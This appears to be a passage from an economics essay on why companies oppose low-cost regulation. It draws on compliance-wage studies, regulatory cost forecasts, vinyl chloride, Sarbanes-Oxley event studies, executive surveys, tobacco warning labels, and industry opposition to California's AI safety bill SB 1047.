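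If companies fear disclosure because of what it will reveal about them, the safest ones should support mandatory disclosure. They lose nothing when everyone has to publish, and they gain if customers switch to them from competitors with worse results. If companies instead fear that a bill will stigmatize the whole industry, even the safest should object, and more to the bill's title and its findings about catastrophe than to its reporting duties. They should object less if the sponsor rewrites the findings, even if the duties stay the same. A company that fears lawsuits would hardly care about that change, unless its lawyers expected a jury to hear the findings.

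## Measured costs: forecasts, outcomes and share prices

The numbers in these models are invented, so the models show how an indirect cost could exceed a direct one but not how often it does. Economists have measured direct costs fairly well by looking at whom companies employ and by comparing regulators' forecasts with what companies later spent. They mostly have to rely on share prices to measure the total cost, and share prices are much harder to interpret.

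### What companies spend on compliance staff

Companies have a reason to exaggerate when asked what regulation costs them. Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used job descriptions instead. They searched the 19,636 tasks in O\*NET, a database of what people in each American occupation do, for words such as "regulation", "permit" and "compliance". After they removed false matches by hand, such as a programmer's "code", 829 tasks remained. A task counts in full if it mentions regulation outright, and at three quarters if it contains only a vaguer word such as "license". If regulation is one of six things a task covers, that weight is divided by six. Averaging an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, gives the share of its working time spent on regulation. Compliance officers have the highest share, at 34.3 percent.

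Trebbi and Zhang then applied these shares to the wages at about 1.2 million workplaces that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed between 2002 and 2014. Suppose a company pays $5 million a year in wages. It has one compliance officer on $100,000, managers who earn $1 million between them and spend 2 percent of their time on regulation, and other staff who earn $3.9 million and spend 0.3 percent. (Only the compliance officer's share comes from the study.) The company's compliance spending is

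$34,300 + $20,000 + $11,700 = $66,000

or 1.32 percent of its wage bill. The average for American firms was 1.34 percent. The median was lower, at 0.8 to 0.9 percent, while about one firm in 200 spent more than 10 percent.

The measure rose sharply at credit-card issuers after a 2009 law restricted their fees, and fell in oil and gas extraction after a 2005 law exempted the industry from environmental rules. But each occupation has the same score in every company and every year, so the measure changes only when a company changes the mix of people it employs or what it pays them. If an AI developer's existing researchers spent a month writing a safety framework, the measure would not change.

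The share of wages spent on compliance rises with workplace size up to about 500 employees, then falls. Many laws exempt small employers, who may also put less effort into complying because inspectors are unlikely to notice them. Very large employers can spread fixed costs over more staff. This complicates the theory of raising rivals' costs, because on these figures the burden is heaviest for medium-sized competitors, not the smallest.

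The 1.34 percent leaves out equipment and outside advisers. Industry surveys that Trebbi and Zhang cite put wages at about 94 percent of compliance costs in finance and 68 percent in manufacturing, so a manufacturer with average compliance wages would spend about 2 percent of its wage bill altogether. The figure also leaves out fines. In the simple model behind the study, a company of a given size chooses its number of compliance staff, R, to minimise

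wR + p × N/R

where w is the wage, p the chance of an inspection, N the number of staff the rules call for and N/R the fine if an inspector comes. The cheapest choice is R = √(pN/w), at which point the company spends exactly as much on compliance staff as it expects to pay in fines. So in this model, compliance wages are only half of what the rules cost the company. The exact half depends on a formula for fines that looks chosen for convenience, but it is a useful warning against treating a wage bill as the whole cost.

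### Forecasts and outcomes

A company has to decide whether to fight a rule before it knows what the rule will cost, so the accuracy of forecasts matters too. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts of direct costs with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast total was too high for 14 rules, too low for 3, and either about right or impossible to judge for the other 11. A forecast generally counted as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it, according to their 1999 working paper of the same title.

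A rule's total cost can fall below the forecast because some companies don't comply. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on cleaner equipment, for a total of $20 million. If half the plants ignore the rule, the total is $10 million, even though the agency was right about the cost per plant. Spending to meet a 1970s limit on fumes from coke ovens fell far below the forecast, largely because companies did not fully comply. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution were too low about as often as too high.

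Better technology accounts for many of the overestimates. An estimate may also be too high because the agency later loosened the rule without updating the estimate, or because it deliberately published an upper bound, expecting to defend the rule in court. Companies also complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high.

The 28 rules are the ones that somebody had gone back to study, so they are not a random sample. Economists also favor rules that use market incentives. Eight of the 25 rules in the working paper did so, and regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of them. Harrington and colleagues also mention a rule that required cars to have a third, high-mounted brake light. It cost about twice the forecast, but they left it out because it concerned neither pollution nor workplaces.

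Later reviews have not overturned the general finding. Legal Planet sums up such studies as showing that official cost estimates are on average too high or about right. Resources for the Future, the research group where Harrington and his co-authors worked, later carried out 34 retrospective reviews of environmental rules, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25 percent, and underestimated the benefits of six. A company that calls a rule useless may therefore be right even if its cost forecast is wrong.

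All these results concern forecasts by regulators. Harrington and colleagues left out industry forecasts because companies may deliberately inflate them, but they cite a 1980 comparison by a consulting firm in which industry overestimated its capital costs by somewhat more than the EPA did. They also describe the best-known example, the US programme to cut the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. Early industry estimates of the cost went as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton traded at $75 in 1997 and about $150 soon after. Prices were this low partly because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal.

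An industry's protests can help make a cost forecast wrong. If its warnings delay a rule by two years and engineers meanwhile find a cheaper method, the final cost will be well below the forecast, though the forecast may have been about right for a rule that took effect immediately. Harrington and colleagues suggest this happened to some extent with the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

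### Vinyl chloride

Factories make PVC, one of the most common plastics, from a gas called vinyl chloride. By January 1974 several workers at one B. F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a liver cancer so rare that it affected no more than 20 or 30 Americans a year. In April OSHA cut the permitted average exposure from 200 parts per million to 50, and in October it set a final limit of 1.

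According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975), vinyl chloride makers told a federal appeals court that production would be infeasible if average levels of the gas had to stay below 2 to 5 parts per million. They said that keeping it to undetectable levels would almost double their costs. PVC makers claimed that they would have great difficulty getting below 10 to 15 parts per million.

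*Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade-magazine article from the same dispute, published in August 1974, reports a study the industry commissioned from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The study estimated that immediately closing every PVC plant in the country would eliminate 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion a year in production. These figures are easy to misuse because they don't measure the cost of complying. The industry's failed forecast was that a limit near zero would make it virtually impossible for the plants to operate.

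The court upheld the limit in January 1975, and the main companies were complying within about 18 months. OSHA's technical consultant had estimated a total cost of around $1 billion, but the companies spent between $228 million and $278 million. Harrington and colleagues recount that a new process for stripping the gas out of the plastic reached the market within a year of the rule, improving production as well as reducing exposure. Costs rose slightly, and the industry lost a little capacity.

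The companies may have believed the limit was infeasible, since OSHA's own consultant had thought so too. Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the court's opinion, told the companies that "they simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities", and Environmental Law Reporter criticised the court for offering cheerful assurance instead of analysis. The court turned out to be right, though it had little evidence when it ruled.

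The companies had also done little to find out what a lower limit would cost. Dow Chemical cut the limit in its own plants from 500 parts per million to 50 in 1961 and recommended that the others do the same, but none did. In 1970 the industry rejected the same advice from University of Michigan researchers whose study its trade association had commissioned. A company that has never tried to meet a standard may sincerely believe that it can't be met, and its forecast will look the same as one invented to deter a regulator.

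Companies may have opposed some cheap rules because they honestly expected them to be expensive. The vinyl chloride estimate was about four times too high, and the highest acid rain estimate was 10 to 20 times the later price of a permit. The acid rain error approaches the factor of 25 needed to justify the campaign in the first worked example. Errors this large are plausible when the equipment needed to comply hasn't been invented yet, but less plausible for a duty to write and publish documents, since a company already knows what its lawyers and engineers earn.

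### What spending records leave out

US regulators routinely count the equipment and running costs that a rule requires. Harrington and colleagues' working paper lists costs they don't count, including managers' distraction, disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation, mainly because nobody has credible data on these for individual rules. *Three Myths about Federal Regulation* similarly argues that people wrongly think of regulatory costs as mostly clerical and forget about lost opportunities. Clerical costs do matter, though, since Trebbi and Zhang report that more than 60 percent of the federal regulations approved since 1980 involved collecting information, for which labour is the main direct cost.

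Some researchers have looked for the missing costs in companies' accounts by measuring how much total costs rise for each extra dollar of reported spending on pollution control. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of steelmakers that found increases of up to $12. Morgenstern and others studied 11 industries and found an increase of only 80 cents, which would mean that cleaner equipment saved money elsewhere in the factory. These results are too far apart to justify estimating total costs by multiplying direct costs by a standard factor.

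Even perfect accounts would leave out much of what companies fear, because some of it never happens. A company might fight a disclosure law because it could lead to a costlier one. If the costlier law never passes, the accounts won't show a loss from it, just as they won't show losses from lawsuits that nobody brings. To measure such fears, economists need data on what people expected at the time, and share prices are the most obvious source.

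### How an event study works

An event study usually has five steps.

1. Find the dates on which news changed the chance that the rule would pass, such as a committee vote or a surprise endorsement.
2. Estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, using several months of earlier prices. This gives an expected return for each date, α + β × market return, where β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market and α is their average return on a day when the market doesn't move.
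3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over all the dates, reversing the sign for news that made the rule less likely.
5. Check whether the total is larger than the shares' ordinary random movements could produce.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, its α is zero and its β is 1.2. On the day a committee approves a bill, the market rises 0.5 percent, so we expect the company's shares to rise 0.6 percent. They fall 1.4 percent instead, so the abnormal return is −2 percent, a loss of $200 million.

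This is not yet the cost of the bill, because the vote only made the bill more likely. If investors thought its chance of passing rose from 40 to 60 percent, then

loss if the bill passes = $200 million ÷ 0.20 = $1 billion

This is the investors' estimate of L in the condition for opposing, so in principle an event study measures the quantity we want. But it needs an estimate of how much the bill's chances of passing changed, and nobody observes that directly. If investors already expected the committee to approve the bill, the share price would hardly move when it did, however much the bill would cost the firm.

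The other difficulty is that share prices also move at random. If a company's abnormal return on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, it will move 2 percent or more, up or down, almost one day in five, so one company's return on one day proves nothing. Averaging over 100 companies would cut the standard deviation to 0.15 percent and make an average fall of 2 percent unmistakable, but only if the companies' random movements were unrelated. Share prices in one industry tend to react to the same news on the same day, so the standard deviation falls by less than that.

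### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Economists have used this method repeatedly on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals. *Market Reaction to Events Surrounding the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Li, Pincus and Rego, 2008) calls it the most important US law on corporate financial reporting since the 1930s. The Act applied to almost every company on the American stock market, so the usual comparison between a company's return and the market's does not work. If the Act lowers all share prices together, the market falls too, and each company's abnormal return is close to zero.

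Ivy Zhang (not the Zhang who co-wrote the study of compliance wages) avoided this problem in *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2007). She used foreign companies whose shares did not trade in the United States to estimate what American returns would have been without the Act. American companies had a significantly negative abnormal return around the key events. *More on SOX costs* (2005), a blog post hostile to the Act, quotes the abstract of Zhang's working paper, which put the loss around the most significant events at $1.4 trillion.

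Direct costs could not plausibly add up to $1.4 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a loss that large is equivalent to $70 billion a year for ever. Trebbi and Zhang estimate that American businesses spent only $51.9 billion on compliance staff for all government rules in 2002, and $26.8 billion more than that in 2014. Even if the Act had caused that whole increase immediately and permanently, the cost would be worth about $536 billion. This sum leaves out outside auditors' fees, but including the wages paid by firms that sell legal and compliance services raises the increase only to $29 billion.

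So either the Act had very large indirect costs or the $1.4 trillion is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt the number. Foreign shares can show how American shares would have responded to world news, but not to American news. Suppose American shares fall 3 percent on a day when foreign shares fall 1 percent. Zhang's method attributes the other 2 percent to the Act. If investors were reacting to another accounting scandal at an American company, the method counts the loss from that scandal as a cost of the Act, which was meant to fix the problem. Scandals also made Congress more likely to act, so the two kinds of news probably tended to come at the same time.

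Other researchers found the opposite. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior* reports that share prices rose abnormally at several events that made the Act more likely to pass, and fell at events that made it less likely. It interprets this as evidence that the benefits to investors significantly outweighed the compliance costs. Li and colleagues also found significantly positive abnormal returns around the legislative events. Since the three studies of this law differ on whether shareholders gained or lost, we can learn very little from the size of the estimated loss.

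Foreign companies that also listed their shares in the United States offer a better comparison, because for a while it was unclear whether the Act would fully apply to them. Their shares fell relative to those of similar companies when it was announced that the Act would fully apply, and rose when it was announced that it would not. General news about American accounting can't easily explain this pattern, which suggests that the Act had a net cost for these companies. They may be unusual, though, because they already had to follow their home countries' rules and so had less to gain from American ones.

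### Managers who lobbied against the Act

The Act was partly a constraint on managers, so their opposition to it may not have served shareholders. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* finds that investors who tried to influence the detailed rules implementing the Act overwhelmingly asked for strict ones, while corporate insiders and business groups asked for lenient ones. Shareholders ultimately pay for compliance, so this is evidence against the view that managers were protecting them. But investors who lobby a regulator may not be typical of all investors.

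The study also found that in the four and a half months before the Act passed, companies whose insiders lobbied against strict disclosure rules had share returns about 10 percent higher than less affected companies. If the rules were going to hurt shareholders, we would expect those companies to have done worse. The result fits better with the explanation that managers were trying to avoid scrutiny that investors welcomed.

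This doesn't contradict Zhang's finding of an overall loss, because the 10 percent is a difference between two groups of companies. If the less affected companies lost 12 percent over the period, the others still lost about 2 percent. The Act could have cost the average company something while helping the companies with the most to hide. Four and a half months is also a very long window for an event study. The companies whose insiders lobbied may have differed in size or industry from the rest, and anything else that favoured such companies that spring and summer would also contribute to the 10 percent.

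The study is decent evidence that, for low-cost rules in general, a firm's opposition can serve its managers at the shareholders' expense. Managers' and shareholders' interests probably conflict more over a law about what managers must tell investors than over one about chemical plants or AI models, where the two groups would share many of the costs.

### What a gap between market loss and direct cost shows

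An event study measures investors' expectations, so the gap between the market loss and a rule's final direct cost includes any error in their forecast. Suppose a careful study finds that a rule with a direct cost of $2 million lowered a company's value by $102 million. Investors may have expected $100 million in indirect costs, or they may have overestimated the direct cost. In 1974, investors had access to the public predictions about vinyl chloride. If they believed them, share prices would have fallen by far more than the rule eventually cost.

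If investors did get the direct cost right, the $100 million could have come from any of the explanations discussed so far:

- a 5-point rise in the chance of a later law that would cost $2 billion
- a 10 percent chance that the company will have to give up a change of plan worth $1 billion
- an extra $5 million a year in expected liability, discounted at 5 percent
- customers' suspicion of the product, if it reduces profit by $5 million a year

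The share price is a single number, so it cannot identify at least four unknowns. The true figure may also combine larger losses with some gains, because the price reflects only their net effect.

Comparing companies can help to separate fear of lawsuits from fear of disclosure as explanations for a fall in share prices. Zhang examined whether prices fell further at companies more affected by particular provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A similar study of a safety law could check whether prices fell most at the companies with the most assets, which would suggest fear of lawsuits, or at those with the worst safety records, which would suggest fear of disclosure. But a large company with many products may well have both more assets and a longer list of accidents, so the two explanations would predict losses at the same companies.

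Dates can also help separate the cost of reporting from the effect of the figures reported. When a public register such as the US Toxics Release Inventory first publishes its figures, the law that created it has already passed, so the cost of filling in the forms should already be in the share price. If share prices fell that day at companies with surprisingly high releases, the fall would reflect what investors had learned from the figures. It would not isolate the effect of bad publicity, because the same figures might make investors expect lawsuits or an expensive clean-up.

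### Share prices and frontier AI developers

An event study of an AI law needs daily share prices. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation came from a funding round, so it can't show how the company's value changed on the day a committee approved a bill. The share price of a listed company that owns part of a private developer is an indirect measure, but most changes in that price will have nothing to do with the developer.

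Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have listed shares, but both companies are so large that an ordinary AI bill would have no detectable effect on their share prices. For a company worth $2 trillion whose abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent a day, one standard deviation is $30 billion. If a bill that cost the company $102 million, the total loss in the first worked example, went from impossible to certain in one day, the effect would be about one three-hundredth of a standard deviation. Averaging over five such companies and ten dates would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2 percent, or $4 billion per company, if all the random movements were unrelated, but that is still far larger than the loss.

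This weakens the share-price test for a conflict of interest between executives and shareholders. At a company this size, the price would hardly move even if shareholders stood to lose $102 million, enough to justify a $5 million campaign. An event study could detect a loss only if investors expected an AI law to cost the largest developers billions of dollars each.

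## Surveys, experiments and internal company documents

The cost of an AI law to a large developer would be hard to detect in its share price, so it may be more useful to ask executives what they worry about. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed others. One question was why companies limit the financial information they publish voluntarily. The executives rated six possible reasons and could agree with as many as they liked.

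The most common reason for limiting disclosure was to avoid setting a precedent that may be difficult to continue. Of the roughly 306 executives of listed companies who answered, 69.6 percent agreed with this reason, 58.8 percent wanted to protect company secrets, and 46.4 percent wanted to avoid lawsuits if later results didn't match a forecast. Only 20.3 percent wanted to avoid scrutiny by regulators.

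### What the executives meant by a precedent

One chief financial officer compared a new disclosure to "getting on a treadmill". Once a company publishes a figure, investors expect it every quarter, whether the news is good or bad. In interviews with Graham and colleagues, several executives said they would not start publishing earnings forecasts because they might later want to stop.

Here the company sets the precedent for itself and investors enforce it, whereas in the precedent effect that Volokh describes, one law makes another more likely. The 69.6 percent figure is therefore better evidence that companies value discretion than that they fear stricter laws later.

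Suppose a company could publish a test result every quarter, with good and bad results equally likely. Publishing a good result would raise its profit by $2 million, and publishing a bad one would lower it by $3 million. If it could publish only the good results, and nobody drew any conclusion when it published nothing, it would gain an average of 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million a quarter. If investors insisted on seeing every result once it started publishing, it would lose an average of $0.5 million a quarter, so it would never start. A law requiring it to publish every result would cost it an average of $2 million a year compared with publishing nothing, even if publishing were free.

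A disclosure law, though, makes competitors publish too, so a company that gives away some of its secrets may learn some of theirs. This makes compulsory disclosure less unwelcome than voluntary disclosure. But the law also removes the company's option to stop reporting and accept any punishment from investors.

The survey also doesn't measure the monetary value of these concerns. An executive can agree that precedents are a concern and still think a disclosure is worth making. Of the executives surveyed, 92.1 percent agreed that voluntary disclosure promotes a reputation for transparent reporting, and 72.1 percent that it gives investors important information that compulsory reports leave out. They weren't asked whether they would pay to defeat a disclosure law. The survey also covered only financial information, and a safety test might reveal more or much less to a competitor than an earnings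 forecast does.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

In the interviews, one chief financial officer said that class-action lawyers use computer programs to find companies whose share price has fallen by more than 20 percent in a few days. The executive thought that the safe harbour for forecasts, which Congress passed in the 1990s, had had virtually no effect. Most of these cases settle out of court, and executives believed that the lawyers ask for slightly less than a trial would cost the company.

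On this account, a safe harbour can fail even if it guarantees that the company would win at trial. If a trial costs the company $3 million, it will pay $2.9 million to avoid one. The safe harbour has to let a judge dismiss the case before the company has spent most of that money. So a company that keeps opposing a bill after legislators add a safe harbour may still be worried about liability, and the test proposed earlier works only if the safe harbour allows early dismissal.

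Fear of lawsuits can also make companies publish more, because investors can sue over bad news that a company withheld as well as over a forecast that turned out wrong. Among the executives who said their companies released bad news faster than good news, 76.8 percent agreed that doing so reduces the risk of lawsuits.

Technology companies were more worried about lawsuits than other companies (61.0 percent compared with 44.1 percent). They were also more worried about precedents (78.0 percent compared with 69.1 percent), but that gap was not statistically significant. Graham and colleagues found a clearer difference by ownership, with executives more likely to cite precedents at companies where insiders owned a lot of the shares. This could mean that insiders want to protect their advantage over other investors.

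### The same questions in China

In *Financial Reporting and Disclosure Practices in China*, Lu, Shin and Zhang (2023) asked many of the same questions of board secretaries, who are in charge of disclosure at listed Chinese companies. A financial magazine sent the survey to 2,094 of them in 2017 and received 207 valid responses. Some of the results appear only in an earlier draft, Lu, Shin and Zhang (2019). The table gives the percentage of respondents who agreed with each reason for limiting voluntary disclosure. Its figures for American private companies come from only about 46 companies in the survey by Graham and colleagues.

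| Reason for publishing less | US listed companies | US private companies | Chinese listed companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a precedent that is hard to continue | 69.6 | 66.7 | 40.1 |
| Protect company secrets | 58.8 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Avoid lawsuits over forecasts | 46.4 | 40.0 | 26.6 |
| Avoid scrutiny by regulators | 20.3 | 31.1 | 21.7 |
| Avoid scrutiny by shareholders and bondholders | 16.8 | 26.7 | 30.0 |

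The Chinese companies were much less worried about lawsuits, as we would expect, since investors there are less likely to sue. This makes the American answers more believable. If executives were only repeating what they learned in business school, their answers would probably not match the local risk of a lawsuit so closely.

The fall in concern about precedents is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies depend less on the stock market for money. If so, investors have less power to make a company keep disclosing what it has disclosed before, which fits the interpretation that American executives had investors in mind when they worried about precedents. But China also requires some earnings forecasts that American companies make voluntarily, and a company needn't worry about setting a precedent with a forecast it already has to publish.

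In China, the main concern was protecting secrets. The founder of Leyard, which makes audio and video products, said in an interview that competitors might copy a new product or business model within a few months if the company disclosed its details. A manager at the steelmaker Baoshan described a way to protect secrets without opposing a disclosure rule. Other companies had complained that detailed reports could help competitors work out their product formulas, and regulators sometimes advised Baoshan on how to categorise its products so that it could leave out the details.

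The private American companies are relevant because several frontier developers are private. They were about as worried about precedents as the listed companies, even though they have no public shareholders to disappoint. Lenders or future investors may therefore have a similar effect. The private companies also cited regulators more often, by 11 percentage points, but with so few companies this gap could easily be due to chance.

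### How far to trust the answers

About nine in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached did not answer, and the Chinese survey had almost the same response rate. Companies that are more relaxed about disclosure may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Lu and colleagues checked that their companies resembled Chinese listed companies in general. The Rotman School of Management, where Lu and Shin work, reports that a second survey with 595 responses supported the findings. Neither check can show how the people who never respond would have answered.

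The low figures for regulators are the least reliable. An executive who hides information from a regulator has reason not to admit it, and Graham and colleagues say that truthful answers to this question may be hard to get. Lu and colleagues have the same concern about their own results. The figure for lawsuits could also be too low, since executives would not want a written record showing that they withheld information because they feared being sued.

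In the same survey, however, 78 percent of the American executives said they would give up some economic value to make their company's earnings look smoother, for instance by delaying maintenance or a profitable project. Many of them argued that this did less harm than reporting a bad quarter, because investors overreact to one. Graham and colleagues concluded that executives also did it partly out of concern for their own careers and reputations. This gives some support to the idea that managers spend a company's money on appearances, though smoothing earnings is very different from lobbying against a law.

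For its most sensitive question, the Chinese survey used a method that would suit a study of lobbying. It asked board secretaries what percentage of Chinese companies misrepresent their performance within the accounting rules, rather than asking about their own company. The average answer was just under 20 percent. A researcher could similarly ask an AI company's policy staff why other developers oppose rules that cost little to follow. The answers would reflect some gossip and rivalry, but the staff would have less reason to protect themselves.

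### Experiments on voluntary action

Surveys record companies' worries, but a company's strategy also depends on how other people respond to it. Maxwell and colleagues argued that firms could forestall a strict law by restraining themselves a little. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad reach a similar conclusion from a model in which activists can also boycott the firm. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether people respond to self-restraint in this way.

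The researchers ran experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The officials' response matters most for a company's strategy because they are closest to writing the rules. It is also the most surprising, since we might expect officials to be harder to satisfy with voluntary programmes.

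In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra described the strategy as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that companies are solving the problem themselves. One of his examples was stock exchange circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and might make a government less likely to impose a tax.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This creates a collective action problem, but a milder one than Olson's. Suppose a strict law would cost each of five companies $200 million, and a voluntary programme would cost each $5 million. If all five join, the law's chance of passing falls by 5 percentage points, which is worth $10 million to each company. Suppose that if only four join, the chance falls by 2 points, which is worth $4 million. A company that dropped out would save $5 million but lose $6 million, so it stays. If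 its departure reduced the effect only from 5 points to 4, it would lose $2 million and so would leave. The more the public insists on full participation, the easier it is for the companies to keep everyone in.

A single developer's safety policy should therefore reduce demand for a law less than a commitment shared by all developers would. If Anthropic adopts strict safeguards and its competitors don't, voters still have a reason to want a law. So a company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to care about its competitors' promises as well as its own.

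The experiments give companies a reason to oppose even a cheap law and offer a voluntary programme instead, since the programme may satisfy people at a lower cost and the company can still change it. But if a modest programme can satisfy people, a modest law might too, and a company that fights such a law may be making a mistake. This second inference is less secure because Malhotra and colleagues tested voluntary programmes, not weak laws.

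Participants in an experiment also respond to a description of a programme that researchers give them. In a real campaign, they might never hear of the programme, or they might hear an activist call it a fraud. Support for a law can recover after an accident. The experiments show that voluntary action can reduce demand for regulation, but they can't show how long the reduction lasts or whether it changes a vote.

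### Tobacco and the warning label

Internal company documents avoid some of these problems because staff wrote them for their work rather than for researchers. These documents are rarely public, but lawsuits by American states in the 1990s ended in settlements that required the main tobacco companies to release millions of pages.

Few rules cost less to follow than one requiring a warning on cigarette packets. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have required packets and advertisements to state that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. The tobacco companies opposed the rule, and in 1965 Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which the industry found much easier to accept.

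The act required the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" on packets but no warning in advertisements. It also prohibited the FTC and the states from requiring any other health statement on packets, or any in advertisements until the middle of 1969. Some states had begun to consider their own rules. The companies therefore got a milder warning than the FTC had wanted and protection from having to print different warnings for different states, and printing the warning cost them little. An industry that fears precedent should accept this kind of law, because it blocked further requirements for several years.

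The label later gave the companies some protection in court too. Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984, and her family's lawsuit reached the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). The Court decided that the 1965 act overrode state rules about labels but did not block lawsuits for damages. A second law, passed in 1969, did block some of them. It strengthened the warning, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and overrode state law in broader terms. Because of that wording, smokers could not sue on the ground that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings. They could still sue over fraud or a broken promise.

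Cigarette companies could not have been sure in 1965 that the warning label would protect them from lawsuits, and the courts took 27 years to settle the question. But the companies had reason to expect the label to help somewhat right away, because it let them argue that the smoker chose to take the risk.

That argument also explains why the companies didn't treat all warnings alike. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine is addictive. A 1980 memo inside the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, reported its lawyers' warning that addiction was the most powerful weapon the other side could have in a lung cancer case. A company could hardly defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. But in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine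 was addictive.

A warning about addiction would cost as much to print as a warning about cancer, but it would weaken the companies' legal defence, while a cancer warning would strengthen it. The difference between them must therefore lie in the indirect cost. The 1980 memo is unusually direct evidence of a liability motive because it links a particular admission to a particular kind of lawsuit. However, it is only one memo, and it reports the views of lawyers, whose job is to focus on legal risk. A company's marketing staff might have given a different reason for disliking the same words.

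Plain packaging is harder to interpret. In 2012 Australia became the first country to require it, removing logos and brand colours from cigarette packets. Tobacco companies argued publicly that the law took away their trademarks and would encourage smuggling. They also warned that other products would be next, and British American Tobacco's Australian campaign showed a beer bottle with a plain label.

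Such a warning is weak evidence of what the companies themselves feared. A tobacco company loses nothing if beer has to come in plain bottles, but it gains an ally if brewers think that could happen. The companies also had an obvious reason to fight that was unrelated to precedent, because the packet was one of the last places where they could advertise. Plain packets cost little to print, but they make expensive brands look much like cheaper ones.

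Australia's plain packaging law did set a precedent, though mainly for cigarettes. France and the United Kingdom introduced plain packets within five years. A tobacco company that sold in many countries therefore had good reason to spend more on opposing the Australian law than its sales there could justify.

Tobacco is an extreme case because cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, and the companies denied this for decades. Frontier developers discuss catastrophic risks openly, so their private and public statements about danger may be much closer than the tobacco companies' were. Their private reasons for opposing a law may still differ from the ones they give publicly.

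## What opponents of California's SB 1047 wrote

AI developers' private reasons for opposing safety laws are mostly unknown, but their public reasons are easy to find. Developers, investors and trade associations wrote long letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered several of them in public. The legislature amended the bill ten times, so letters from May and late August address quite different versions of it.

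### What the bill required

The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (adjusting it with additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener said the bill applied to no existing model, according to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*.

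SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or at least $500 million of damage from such a cyberattack. The definition also covered harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity.

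Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. It could change the protocol if it published the new version within 30 days. Regardless of the protocol, the developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

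The Future Society estimated the cost of similar European duties at about €1.4 million for a model of this size, which would be between 1 and 2 percent of the cost of training the cheapest covered model. SB 1047 was therefore fairly cheap to follow. But it went further than the RAISE Act's publishing duties, because its ban on unreasonably risky releases could keep a developer from releasing a finished product.

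### How the bill changed

The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. The most important changes came in amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill.

| | Text of 3 July | After the August amendments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's statement to the state | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
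| Civil penalties | Possible for a breach that harmed nobody | Only after harm, or with an imminent threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to oversee its work |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning with less than $10 million of computing power | No permanent exemption | Permanently exempt |
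| Safety protocol | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |

Under the July text, the fine was 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, the fines would be $10 million and $30 million, ten times those in the amended RAISE Act.

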